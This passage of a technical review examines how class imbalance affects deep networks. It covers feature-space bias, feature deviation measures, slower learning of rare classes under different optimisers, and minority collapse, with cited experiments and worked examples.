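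The 14 points are still a rough estimate of feature-space bias. The balanced version of CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images and the long-tailed version about 12,400, so the gap also reflects training on a quarter of the data. The figures are also averages over all ten classes. Head classes probably lost less than the average and tail classes more, but the published numbers don't show how much.

The overlap between the images used for the refit and those used to train the backbone is another problem. The backbone was trained on all 5,000 images of the largest class but only 50 of the smallest. Features of training images cluster more tightly than those of new images, so the refitted classifier learns from head classes that look more compact than they will at test time. Refitting on images that weren't used to train the backbone would probably recover somewhat more accuracy.

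The shortfall also depends on how the backbone was trained. Bhat and colleagues reached 81.1% on CIFAR-10-LT by updating only the classifier, even though their imbalance factor was 200 and they had no extra data. The 78.6% in the table is therefore an upper limit for only one backbone. On ImageNet-LT, a similar refit had shown that a good deal of cRT's remaining error came from the classifier.

### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

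A nearest-neighbour test labels each image by a vote among the images whose features are closest to its own. It fits no weights, so it avoids the bias towards head classes that long weight vectors cause.

In *Deep Over-sampling Framework for Classifying Imbalanced Data*, Ando and Huang (2017) experimented on a version of MNIST with rotated digits on image backgrounds. They picked four digits at random, removed 90% of those digits' training images, trained a network, and repeated this ten times. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right) with recall (the share of the class's images that the model finds).

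| Method | Balanced training | Rare digits | Common digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own classifier | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours on its features | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The rare digits changed from trial to trial, so differences in difficulty should mostly average out, which makes the balanced score a fair baseline for both groups. Rare digits lost 0.33 under the network's own classifier but only 0.10 under nearest neighbours. Replacing the classifier therefore removed about two-thirds of the loss in this experiment, a larger share than the refit recovered in any row of the previous table.

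The class prior can creep back in through the pool of neighbours. If the pool is the long-tailed training set, then wherever a rare and a common digit are equally likely, ten of every eleven neighbours belong to the common digit. Ando and Huang do not specify the pool for this test. A skewed pool should push recall for the rare digits well below precision, however, and the two came out almost equal (0.67 and 0.65), so the effect was probably small. (For the network's own classifier they list a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.86, the reverse of what a bias against rare digits would produce. The two columns are probably swapped, which would not affect F1.)

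### The distance between training and test features

Feature deviation measures how far a class's average feature moves between training images and test images. Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, compute it as

$$\text{dis}(c) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big\|\,\text{mean}\big(S_K(\text{training features of } c)\big) - \text{mean}\big(\text{test features of } c\big)\Big\|_2,$$

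after scaling every feature vector to length one. $S_K$ draws $K$ training images at random, where $K$ is the size of the smallest class, and the calculation averages over $R = 1{,}000$ draws. The subsampling is essential. An average over 50 images is noisier than one over 5,000, so without it small classes would show more deviation by chance alone.

The same three researchers and a fourth, Chen, had introduced the measure in *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020). On CIFAR-10, with class sizes ranging from 5,000 images down to 50, deviation was larger for classes with fewer images. The trend was absent after balanced training, so it is unlikely that the small classes just happened to be harder to learn. It was also absent when the features were fixed in advance, which suggests that the backbone overfits the few images it has of rare classes.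 Shi and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch when they fine-tuned a pretrained model.

In the 2021 study, deviation rose during training. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, two with 5,000 training images and two with 50. By epoch 160 the network separated the training images almost perfectly, yet most test images of the small classes lay near the boundary with a large class or beyond it. Weakening the features of the large classes during training reduced the deviation and raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.7%. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the number of rare-class images does not by itself determine the size of the deviation.

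A large deviation doesn't always mean that the features separate the classes badly. Suppose that a common class has features centered at 0 and that the test images of a rare class are centered at 3, both with variance 1, but the backbone centers the rare training images at 6. A boundary halfway between the training averages lies at 3 and classifies only half of the rare test images correctly, while an oracle classifier would put it at 1.5 and get 93.3% on both classes. Features can also separate the classes badly when the deviation is zero. If the rare class is centered at 0.5 in both training and testing, no boundary gets more than 59.9% on both classes.

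Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, compare ranges instead of averages. For each feature and class they take the smallest and largest values among the training images and measure how far the test images go beyond them. With $m_j$ and $M_j$ for the minimum and maximum of feature $j$, and $d$ features in all, the gap for a class is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\max\big(0,\,m_j^{\text{train}}-m_j^{\text{test}}\big)+\max\big(0,\,M_j^{\text{test}}-M_j^{\text{train}}\big)\Big].$$

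Dablain and colleagues found that the gap between the ranges of training and test features tended to widen as classes became smaller, on four datasets and with four losses. But it would widen even if the features were perfect, because a small sample seldom includes extreme values. Suppose a feature has the same normal distribution in training and testing, and there are 1,000 test images. With 5,000 training images, the test maximum exceeds the training maximum by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations, counting the excess as zero when the test maximum is lower. With 50 training images, the average is about 1.0. Dablain and colleagues don't correct for class size, so their curves reflect both this sampling effect and any real change in the features.

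They also found that the gap was two to almost four times as wide for false positives as for correct predictions. But false positives for a class, as the term is usually used, are images of other classes, which would fall outside the class's range under any training. Their remedy shows another limit of the measure, because adding synthetic points to the training features narrows the gap without changing the backbone.

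*Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance* (2019) reports a similar shift in image segmentation, where a network labels individual pixels. Compared with the training examples, test examples of the rare class shifted toward and across the decision boundary, while those of the common class did not. The shift was measured in the logits, which depend on the classifier as well as the features.

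### Spread and distance on test images

Another approach compares the spread of a class's features with their distance from those of other classes. Computing this ratio on test images avoids the effect of memorisation, which can make training features look more tightly clustered than features of new images.

The difference in this ratio between Few and Many classes depends heavily on the architecture. In the CIFAR-100-LT measurements in *Mixture of Balanced Information Bottlenecks for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, plain Balanced Softmax gives Few classes a ratio 0.22 higher (worse) than Many classes. A variant labelled as having an added MLP (a small stack of extra layers) lowers the ratio to 0.85 for Many and 1.29 for Few, but doubles the difference to 0.44.

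The ratio also includes scatter that doesn't reduce accuracy. If two classes have means 4 apart and variance 1 along a single feature, the best boundary classifies 97.7% of each class correctly. Adding 49 features of pure noise, each with variance 1, doesn't change that accuracy, but it raises the typical distance of an image from its class mean from 0.8 to about 7.

Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, related a feature separability score to classification accuracy using 185,432 images of 16 cell types from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. The score compares how similar features are within a cell type and between types. In a regression predicting F1, its coefficient was 1.650, against 0.004 for the mismatch between training and real-world class frequencies, which they describe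 as a 412-fold greater influence.

The factor of 412 depends on the units. If the coefficients are in raw units, raising the separability score from 0.3 to 0.5 is associated with an F1 increase of 0.33, and changing the frequency mismatch from 1.1 to 20 with an increase of about 0.08. Separability still matters more, but by a much smaller factor. The result is also a correlation across cell types, and a cell type that is hard under any training will have both low separability and low F1. The separability score was only modestly better than chance at predicting when prior correction was needed, with an area under the curve of 0.61 (chance is 0.5).

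### How many features a class relies on

In the oracle-test study, Dablain and colleagues also looked at which features the network uses. A class's logit is a sum of contributions, each a feature multiplied by its weight for that class. They counted how many of the largest contributions it takes to exceed the entire logit of the runner-up class. In their long-tailed CIFAR-10 network, which has 64 features, two were enough for more than 90% of the training images in the four smallest classes. The larger classes usually needed more.

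The largest average contribution was 8.3 for those four classes and 2.6 for the other six. After balanced training, it was between 1.5 and 3.4 for every class, so the pattern comes from the long-tailed training set, not the classes themselves. It also comes mainly from the backbone, since the top contributions in the two smallest classes exceeded 8 while the corresponding weights were only about 1.2.

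Relying on a few strong features is risky if new images don't show them. But this reliance alone is weak evidence of poor separation, since one reliable feature can be enough. The small number of features may also partly reflect the size of the sample. Dablain and colleagues count the features needed to cover every training image of a class, and 50 images will tend to need fewer features than 5,000 images, even if the backbone treats both classes alike.

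### Separating imbalance from scarcity

Balanced training on the full dataset changes two things for a tail class: it removes the larger rivals and supplies more images of the class itself. Telling these apart takes another backbone, $f_{\text{small}}$, trained on a balanced set in which every class is as small as the tail. Feature-space bias then splits into

$$B(c) = \underbrace{A(f_{\text{balanced}},c)-A(f_{\text{small}},c)}_{\text{cost of scarcity}} + \underbrace{A(f_{\text{small}},c)-A(f_{\text{long-tailed}},c)}_{\text{cost of enlarging the head classes}}.$$

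The cost of enlarging the head classes can be negative, because their images may teach the backbone features that the tail classes share.

Dablain and colleagues did not train on such a small balanced set, which for CIFAR-10 would have had 50 images per class, so we cannot split their 14 points this way. Ando and Huang's test also lacks this control.

The closest experiment measures accuracy instead of testing the features separately. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, trained networks on photographs of 1,000 bird species. They started with ten images per species and then added more for only some species. The table shows accuracy on the 900 tail species when the other 100 formed the head. In the last column, the network could choose only among tail species.

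| Images per head species | Images per tail species | Tail accuracy, all species allowed | Tail accuracy, tail species only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

Increasing the imbalance factor from 1 to 100 raised accuracy on the tail species by 15.9 points when the model had to choose only among those 900 species, although each still had the same ten training images. The choice was the same in both cases, so the gain probably comes mostly from better features. Giving every species 100 images raised tail accuracy far more, even though that balanced set has slightly fewer images in total (100,000) than the set with 1,000 images per head species (109,000).

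If we use accuracy among the tail species in place of $A(f,c)$, the bias is 73.2 − 50.9 = 22.3 points. Scarcity adds 38.2 points, and enlarging the head classes subtracts 15.9. The substitution is imperfect because the accuracies come from each network's own classifier, and classifiers trained on ten images per species do worse than oracle classifiers would.

Van Horn and Perona concluded that transfer between classes was negligible. This describes the features less well than it describes the accuracy with all species allowed, where competition from the head species offset most of the benefit. The variety of head classes also seems to matter. In other experiments, they put the same 100,000 head images into only ten species, and accuracy among the tail species rose by just 4.4 points, from 33.4% to 37.8%.

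The setting favors a good outcome, though, because the network started from ImageNet features, training ended at the best validation accuracy, and all the classes were birds. A backbone trained from scratch on unrelated classes might benefit less or be harmed. The one small CIFAR-10 class that Liu and Liu followed kept its accuracy as the other classes grew, though.

The bird results also help to interpret the expert networks of Sharma and colleagues, which raised Few accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 5.7% to 45.7% using a hint about each test image's group. For the bird network trained with 1,000 images of each of 100 head species, excluding those species from the possible answers raised tail accuracy by 12.3 points without changing any weights, so a jump of this kind does not prove that scarcity was harmless.

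Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, make a looser comparison across 30 two-class datasets. A mammography dataset and a bacterial protein dataset had similar imbalance (about 42 to 1 and 36 to 1) and similarly separated classes. The network neglected the rare class early in training only on the protein data, which had seven rare examples. Mustapha and colleagues attribute this to the tiny sample, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. The study measures accuracy and loss, not features, and its balanced comparison uses a different dataset, Iris, whose classes are easy to separate.

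### A diagnostic for an existing model

Someone who has only long-tailed data can't run the oracle test on the real tail classes, but can turn some head classes into artificial tail classes and test those.

1. Set aside at least 100 images of every head class, and keep them out of all backbone training. Divide them into a part for fitting classifiers and a part for testing.
2. Train the usual network on the remaining data. Call its backbone "full".
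3. Choose several head classes at random, cut them to the size of a typical tail class, and train again with everything else unchanged. Call this backbone "cut".
4. Cut every class to that size and train a third backbone, "small".
5. Freeze each backbone and fit a linear classifier for the head classes on the set-aside images. Researchers commonly use the same kind of linear test to compare self-supervised features.
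6. Measure accuracy on the classes chosen in step 3. For the "cut" network, also measure its original classifier after prior correction, with only head classes allowed as answers. Comparing both classifiers on one saved backbone, as Terven and colleagues did, ensures that any difference lies in the classifier.

| Result on the chosen classes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Cut" nearly matches "full" after refitting, but its original classifier is much worse | The features are adequate and the boundary is wrong. Retraining the classifier or estimating the boundary better should help. |
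| "Cut" is well below "full", and "small" is no better than "cut" | Scarcity has limited the features. The class needs more varied images or features learned elsewhere. |
| "Cut" is well below "full", and "small" is better than "cut" | The larger classes have harmed the features, so the way the backbone trains needs to change. |
| "Full" is already poor | The class is hard even with many examples. |

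Several of these can be true at once, and the size of each difference shows which matters most. Each backbone needs to be trained from a few random starts, because a difference smaller than the variation between runs is weak evidence. Measuring feature deviation with equal subsampling takes less compute because it needs no retraining. It can show that a backbone has overfitted its rare images, but not whether a better boundary would solve the problem. The diagnostic assumes that real tail classes behave like head classes with most of their images removed, which may not hold if rare classes are unusually varied or unusually similar to other classes.

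## Why does training learn the features of rare classes later and less fully?

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The gradient sets that direction, and it is a weighted sum over the classes:

$$\nabla L = \sum_k \pi_k\, g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the average gradient over the images of class $k$. A rare class has little weight in this sum. It can compensate with a large $g_k$, which it has while the network is badly wrong about its images. But at the start of training the network is about equally wrong about every class, so the frequencies decide.

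### The first step with two classes

Suppose 99% of images belong to a common class and have features (1, 0), and 1% belong to a rare class and have features (0.8, 0.6). The classes share the first feature, and only rare images have the second. A linear classifier scores each image by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. A positive score means "rare". Both weights start at zero, so every image initially gets a 50% probability for each class.

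Each image contributes to the gradient its feature vector times the probability the model gives to the wrong class. The common class contributes 0.99 × 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.495, 0), and the rare class contributes −0.01 × 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.004, −0.003). After a step of size 1, the weights are −0.491 and 0.003. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.48 on common images and rises from 0.69 to 0.91 on rare ones. The second weight, the one that could separate the classes, has hardly changed.

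With equal class counts, the same step gives weights of −0.05 and 0.15. Both losses fall, and the separating feature gets the larger update, 50 times its previous one.

In the imbalanced case, the loss on rare images rises until the model's average error on common images is below 1/79 of its error on rare ones, and only then starts to fall. With small steps, this happens when the loss on rare images has reached about 3.1 and the model assigns them a 96% probability of being common.

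### When the loss on a rare class rises

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, give the general condition. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the gradients of two classes, and let $C$ be the length of the other class's contribution divided by the length of this class's own. For a small enough step, the loss on this class falls if

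$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0.$$

In the example, $\cos\alpha = -0.8$ and $C = 99$, so the left side is −78. With equal counts it is 0.2. At a ratio of 99, the condition fails when the two gradients are more than about 90.6 degrees apart.

The theorem covers gradient descent on the whole training set, for losses that are smooth and have bounded gradients. If the condition holds at every step, the gradient of each class's loss shrinks towards zero at a guaranteed rate. Francazi and colleagues also show that without the condition no such guarantee is possible, even for convex losses. The class counts matter only through $C$, and they are closely linked to $C$ only early in training. Later, a class that is harder to learn could produce the same disparity between gradients.

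In an experiment with an imbalance of 60 to 1, accuracy on the common class rose to 100% within the first epoch and accuracy on the rare class dropped to zero. Francazi and colleagues call this the minority initial drop. The drop disappeared when they scaled each class's gradient to length one before adding the two. After about 200 epochs, this version had passed the best performance ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500 epochs.

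Scaling up the rare class's gradient is not enough when training uses small random batches, as it nearly always does. At an imbalance of 60 to 1, a batch of 128 images contains about two rare ones. An average over two images is nearly eight times as noisy as an average over 126, so the rare class's gradient often points in a poor direction, and scaling it to full length also amplifies the noise. Using batches with equal numbers of images from each class removed the drop in all of their experiments. Over-sampling provides this benefit early in training, while the harm from memorising repeated images comes later.

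A drop in average loss is weak evidence of feature learning, because much of it can come from learning the class prior. A model that ignores the image and always predicts 99% common and 1% rare has a loss of 4.6 on rare images, up from an initial 0.69, but its average loss is only 0.056. Gradient descent can therefore remove more than nine-tenths of the average loss without learning any features. Prior correction would undo this increase in loss on rare images. The effect on the backbone depends on how much its features improve while the common class dominates the updates.

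For the rare class to be learned later, the classes also have to conflict. In most of the 30 two-class datasets that Mustapha and colleagues studied, the loss on the rare class rose before it fell. One exception was a network-intrusion dataset with an imbalance of 110 to 1, where the model learned both classes at the same pace and generalised well to both. Its classes form two well-separated clusters. This fits the condition above, since the gradients of classes that share few features barely oppose each other.

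### How frequency sets the growth of a feature

Deep networks also learn rare classes late because the backbone and the classifier depend on each other. A feature is useful only if the classifier gives it weight, and the classifier gives weight only to features the backbone produces. Each therefore grows in proportion to the other, so a rare class that starts slowly falls further behind.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) compares one-layer and two-layer linear models on data where the average inputs of the classes point at right angles to each other. With one layer and a noise variance of 0.125, gradient descent learns the direction of class $c$ at a rate proportional to $\pi_c + 0.125$, where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the data, so a class with 1% of the data takes 4.6 times as long to learn as one with 50%. With two layers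 and small initial weights, the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/\pi_c$, so the smaller class takes about 50 times as long.

The simplified network that Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed first learns to tell large classes apart, then large classes from small ones, and finally small classes from each other. Prior correction can't help distinguish two small classes if they are equally rare.

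Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, study how individual neurons acquire features. Contrastive learning needs no class labels. It trains a network to give similar outputs for two related views of the same example and dissimilar outputs for unrelated examples. In their model, each input is a set of tokens, and each token is a sum of a few features plus noise:

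$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The $d$ columns of $M$ are the feature directions, which are all at right angles to each other. Most entries of $z$ are zero, and feature $j$ is present with probability proportional to its frequency $\epsilon_j$. The network has one attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a layer of $m$ neurons.

Early in training, the alignment of a neuron's weights with feature $j$ grows at each step by a factor of at least

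$$1 - \eta\lambda + \epsilon_j\,\frac{\eta\, C \log\log d}{d},$$

apart from a small error term. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $C$ is a constant. The last term contains $\epsilon_j$ because only examples that contain a feature can strengthen it. The penalty, by contrast, applies at every step. If it outweighs the last term, the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

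Small differences in this factor compound quickly. If alignment with a common feature grows by 1% per step and alignment with a feature ten times rarer grows by 0.1%, then after 500 steps the first has grown 145-fold and the second 1.6-fold.

### How few neurons specialise

A few neurons, which Liao and colleagues call lucky neurons, happen to start out aligned with mainly one feature. Their alignment strengthens in the second stage of training, while most other neurons learn mixtures of features. Lucky neurons matter for classification because a linear classifier can easily use a feature that has its own neuron.

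By the end of training, the theory guarantees each feature at least on the order of

$$m \cdot d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$$

specialised neurons, where $\epsilon_{\max}$ and $\epsilon_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest feature frequencies. Take 100 features and 10,000 neurons, and ignore constants. If all features are equally common, each gets at least 100 neurons. If the most common feature is merely twice as frequent as the rarest, the guarantee falls to 0.0001 of a neuron, and it would take 100 million neurons to guarantee one. Meanwhile, the limit on how many features a neuron may mix rises from 1 to about 32.

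Liao and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of specialised neurons. The true number could be much higher, so the bound doesn't establish their conclusion that imbalance reduces it. The bound is also the same for common and rare features, so it can't show that rare ones get fewer neurons. The theorem's upper limit on the strength of a feature's final alignment does depend on that feature's frequency, and is proportional to $\epsilon_j/\epsilon_{\max}$. Rare features may therefore remain weaker when the training loss is already small.

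The theory is about rare features, which a rare class may not have. If a rare bird differs from other birds only in its combination of common colors and shapes, images of common birds will train most of the features it needs. This plausibly explains why adding images of common species helped Van Horn and Perona's network tell rare species apart. The features most at risk of being learned late and less fully are those that only a rare class uses.

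### What pruning changes

Liao and colleagues also analyse a remedy that earlier researchers had developed by experiment. At each training step:

1. Temporarily switch off the fraction of neurons with the smallest weights.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with the remaining neurons.
3. Update the full network, including the neurons that were off.

Neurons for rare features tend to have small weights, so pruning switches them off most often. Examples that depend on those features then have a higher loss and contribute a larger share of the gradient. In effect, pruning re-weights individual examples without needing their labels. In the theory, the extra growth per step is of order $1/d$ for the rarest feature and $1/d^2$ for the others, and the final strength of the rare feature no longer depends on the frequency ratio. The proof assumes that pruning removes only neurons for the rarest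 feature and that all other features are about equally strong.

In the experiments, the trained network was frozen and a linear classifier was fitted on its features. The gap is the accuracy on the fifth of classes with the most examples minus the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest.

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | Accuracy, no pruning | Accuracy, pruning | Gap, no pruning | Gap, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
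| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 74.2 | 81.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 51.2 | 56.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 47.1 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Pruning clearly improves the features, but the table only partly supports the explanation. On CIFAR-10-LT at imbalance factor 100, accuracy rises by 7 points but the gap between large and small classes hardly changes, so both gained about equally. The gap shrinks more on CIFAR-100-LT, by 2.7 points, though most of the gain there was also shared by both. Pruning does little on balanced data, which fits the explanation. But the long-tailed datasets also have far fewer images than the balanced ones, so pruning may just be reducing overfitting.

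### Why the optimiser matters

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight used only for a rare class moves slowly. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has one weight per class. The loss for class $k$ is $\tfrac12 w_k^2$, weighted by the class's share of the data, $\pi_k$. With step size $a$, each step multiplies $w_k$ by $1 - a\pi_k$. For $a = 1$, ten steps reduce the weight of a class with half the data to 0.1% of its starting value, but leave the weight of a class with 0.5% of the data at 95%. A much larger step size would make training unstable for the common class.

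Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A simplified version, sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction, so the factor $\pi_k$ cancels. For a simple problem in which all images of a class are identical and the classes have nothing in common, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ after time $t$ is of order $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on $\pi_k$.

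One experiment added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to MNIST. The new images, which made up half of the data, were copies of existing ones with a barcode in the corner to mark the class. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while the Adam optimiser made progress on both halves of the data. On ImageNet, SGD, the standard form of gradient descent that uses random batches, did about as well as Adam when classes were equally common but fell behind when class sizes dropped off steeply. The gap also appeared when every training step used the full dataset, so the absence of rare classes from many batches cannot be the main cause.

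All of this concerns training loss. A network that learns 10,000 barcodes has fitted its rare classes, but this is not evidence that it would recognise new examples of a real rare class.

Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, study how long training stays in a phase where every step favors the majority, regardless of which small group of examples is the minority. Let $\psi$ measure the strength of the minority's gradient, which is roughly proportional to the minority's share of the data. The phase ends when the total gradient has shrunk to about $\psi$ times a factor that depends on the size of the weights.

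Under gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, and during this phase that rate is at least of order $\psi^2$. The total loss to remove is finite, so the phase can last at most on the order of $1/\psi^2$. Sign descent moves at a fixed speed, so its loss falls at a rate proportional to the gradient's size, and its bound is of order $1/\psi$. Making the minority ten times weaker thus multiplies gradient descent's bound by 100 and sign descent's by 10. These are worst cases, and Lezane and colleagues caution that sign descent need not be faster on every problem. In linear regression on two real datasets, a tenfold weaker minority raised gradient descent's time relative to sign descent's by factors of about 8 and 2.3.

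They also compared optimisers on CIFAR-10 with fewer images in the car class. The third optimiser, Muon, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and takes equally large steps in all the main directions of its gradient. The accuracies are averages over the first 30 iterations.

| Optimiser | Cars | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.0 | 92.9 |
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| Muon | 96.5 | 98.4 |

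Accuracy on both groups reached 99% after iteration 40, so the table shows a difference in learning speed. The contrast was starker with a small language model, where the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) rose and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout the experiment with SGD.

Which newer optimizer works best for rare classes depends on the problem. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, a 2025 paper, proves for a one-layer model that Muon learns all classes evenly, whereas Adam's errors can differ widely between classes depending on how the features are arranged. Kunstner and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorem by giving every class its own coordinate, a setup they acknowledge favors sign descent. However, Adam beat Muon on the worst-performing group when Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge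 whether one sentence follows from another.

### Slower learning and a worse end state

A delay is harmless if training continues long enough. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured the delay in *When majority rules, minority loses* by cutting one CIFAR-10 class from 5,000 images to 50. With ResNet-18, a standard network, training accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs and took almost four times as many epochs as overall accuracy to reach 90%. For the much larger ResNet-101 the factor was about 2.5, and when the class kept 4,000 images there was no delay. A better optimiser doesn't reliably remove the delay. Bachoc and colleagues found a similar relative delay in preliminary runs with AdamW, and Mustapha and colleagues saw the early drop with Adam.

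In most of Mustapha and colleagues' datasets, the networks eventually classified every rare training example correctly but still did worse on new rare examples than on new common ones. Over-sampling narrowed this gap, but it remained large on the most imbalanced datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, more than doubling the length of ordinary training on ImageNet-LT raised accuracy on the Few classes by only four points. Training for much longer also risks minority collapse, in which rare classes become hard to tell apart.

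In Vasudeva and colleagues' one-layer model, gradient descent and an idealised Muon learn at different speeds but reach the same final weights. With a noise variance of 0.125, the final weight is 0.8 for a class with half the data and 0.07 for a class with 1%. Longer training does not change these values. Multiplying each class's weight by its own constant would restore the balance, so the small weight is a problem with the classifier's scale, not a loss of information.

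Deep networks can reach different solutions, and the optimiser can affect the features they learn. Vasudeva and colleagues used SGD, Adam and Muon to train networks to tell cars from trucks in images with a handwritten digit on top. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, so a network could classify most images correctly from the digit alone. They then froze each backbone and fitted a new classifier on data balanced across the combinations of digit and vehicle. On the worst combination, features from Adam and Muon did much better than features from SGD. However, the rare group was an unusual combination within each class, not a rare class.

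Francazi and colleagues' results also suggest that the early phase can have lasting effects, because balancing the gradients improved accuracy on test data as well as training data. They cite Ye and colleagues' argument that the initial drop itself causes overfitting. If so, avoiding the delay would improve the final features, but training until the rare class catches up would not. However, the experiment measured whole networks, so the gain could also come from the classifier.

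After training, a useful first check is the model's accuracy on the training images from rare classes. If it is low, the network has not yet fit those images, and more training or a different optimiser may help. If it is near 100% but test accuracy on those classes is poor, the delay is over, and the problem lies in what the network learned from the images or where it placed the decision boundary. Large language models are a partial exception because they often see each piece of text only once. Their training and test losses stay close, so slow learning of rare words directly worsens performance on new text, and this deficit becomes permanent when training stops.

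## What happens to rare classes in feature space at the end of training?

Training usually continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 that on balanced data the features then settle into a very regular pattern, which they called neural collapse. Imbalance distorts the pattern, and in extreme cases several rare classes end up at the same point.

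### Equal angles on balanced data

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, describe neural collapse by four properties:

- All training images of a class have nearly the same features, so each class shrinks to its mean.
- The class means, measured from their common center, have equal lengths and spread out at the largest equal angles possible.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
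- The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is $-1/(K-1)$. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, 96.4 degrees for ten, and barely more than 90 degrees for a thousand. It is the same whether or not two classes look alike, so on the training images, cats end up as far from dogs as from trucks.

To explain this, Fang and colleagues removed every layer below the classifier and let the optimiser choose the feature vector $h_{k,i}$ of each training image directly. The only other unknowns are the class weight vectors $w_k$, which form the rows of $W$:

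$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(W h_{k,i},\,k)\quad\text{with}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\|w_k\|^2\le E_W,\quad \frac1K\sum_k\frac1{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2\le E_H .$$

The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ on the average squared lengths stand in for weight decay, the usual L2 penalty on a network's weights. Treating features as free variables is reasonable to the extent that a large network can map its training images to almost any features.

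Fang and colleagues prove that with equal class sizes, every optimal solution of this model shows neural collapse. When class sizes are unequal, each class's features still shrink to a single point, because once the classifier is fixed, the optimisation problem is the same for every image in a class, and with a penalty on feature length it has only one solution (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022, *Imbalance Trouble*).

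### Minority collapse

The angles are no longer equal when the classes are imbalanced. Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for ten classes, each either large or small. As the imbalance factor rose, the weight vectors of the rare classes moved closer together until, at a finite imbalance factor, they became identical, an effect called minority collapse. Their theorem covers only the limit of infinite imbalance, so the finite threshold was at first a numerical result.

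Rare classes collapse together because vector length is limited. Separating them uses some of that length, and when they contribute very little to the average loss, the model can reduce the loss more by using the length for common classes.

A network whose rare classes share one weight vector gives them equal probabilities for every image. It also stops learning to separate them. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image's features is

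$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \sum_c p_c\,w_c - w_y ,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. If two classes have the same $w$, swapping their labels leaves this gradient unchanged. In the free-feature model, their features therefore merge too. Not even an oracle classifier could then separate them, because no information is left in the features to tell them apart.

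Fang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks. They trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for 350 epochs, keeping three, five or seven classes at full size and shrinking the rest. The angles between the rare classes' weight vectors did fall to zero. This collapse happened at a lower imbalance factor when weight decay was stronger or there were more head classes. With seven head classes, ResNet-18 collapsed only at an imbalance factor of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST. The head classes had 5,000 and 6,000 images respectively, so each rare class had only one image on CIFAR-10 and two on Fashion-MNIST.

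Classes this small would do badly even without imbalance, so another experiment kept the rare classes at five or six images each and made the head classes either the same size or 1,000 times larger. The larger head classes lowered test accuracy on the rare classes, sometimes to below 10%. Fang and colleagues estimate that at this ratio collapse "has occurred or is about to occur". But the networks labelled many rare images as head classes. The class prior alone could cause this, and the experiment did not correct for the prior. In Van Horn and Perona's bird experiment, by contrast, larger head classes helped the network tell rare species apart.

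The angles also measure the classifier's weight vectors, not the features themselves. In a real network, two rare classes could share a weight vector and still have somewhat different features, because their images differ. Testing the features with an oracle classifier would show how much of that difference remains.

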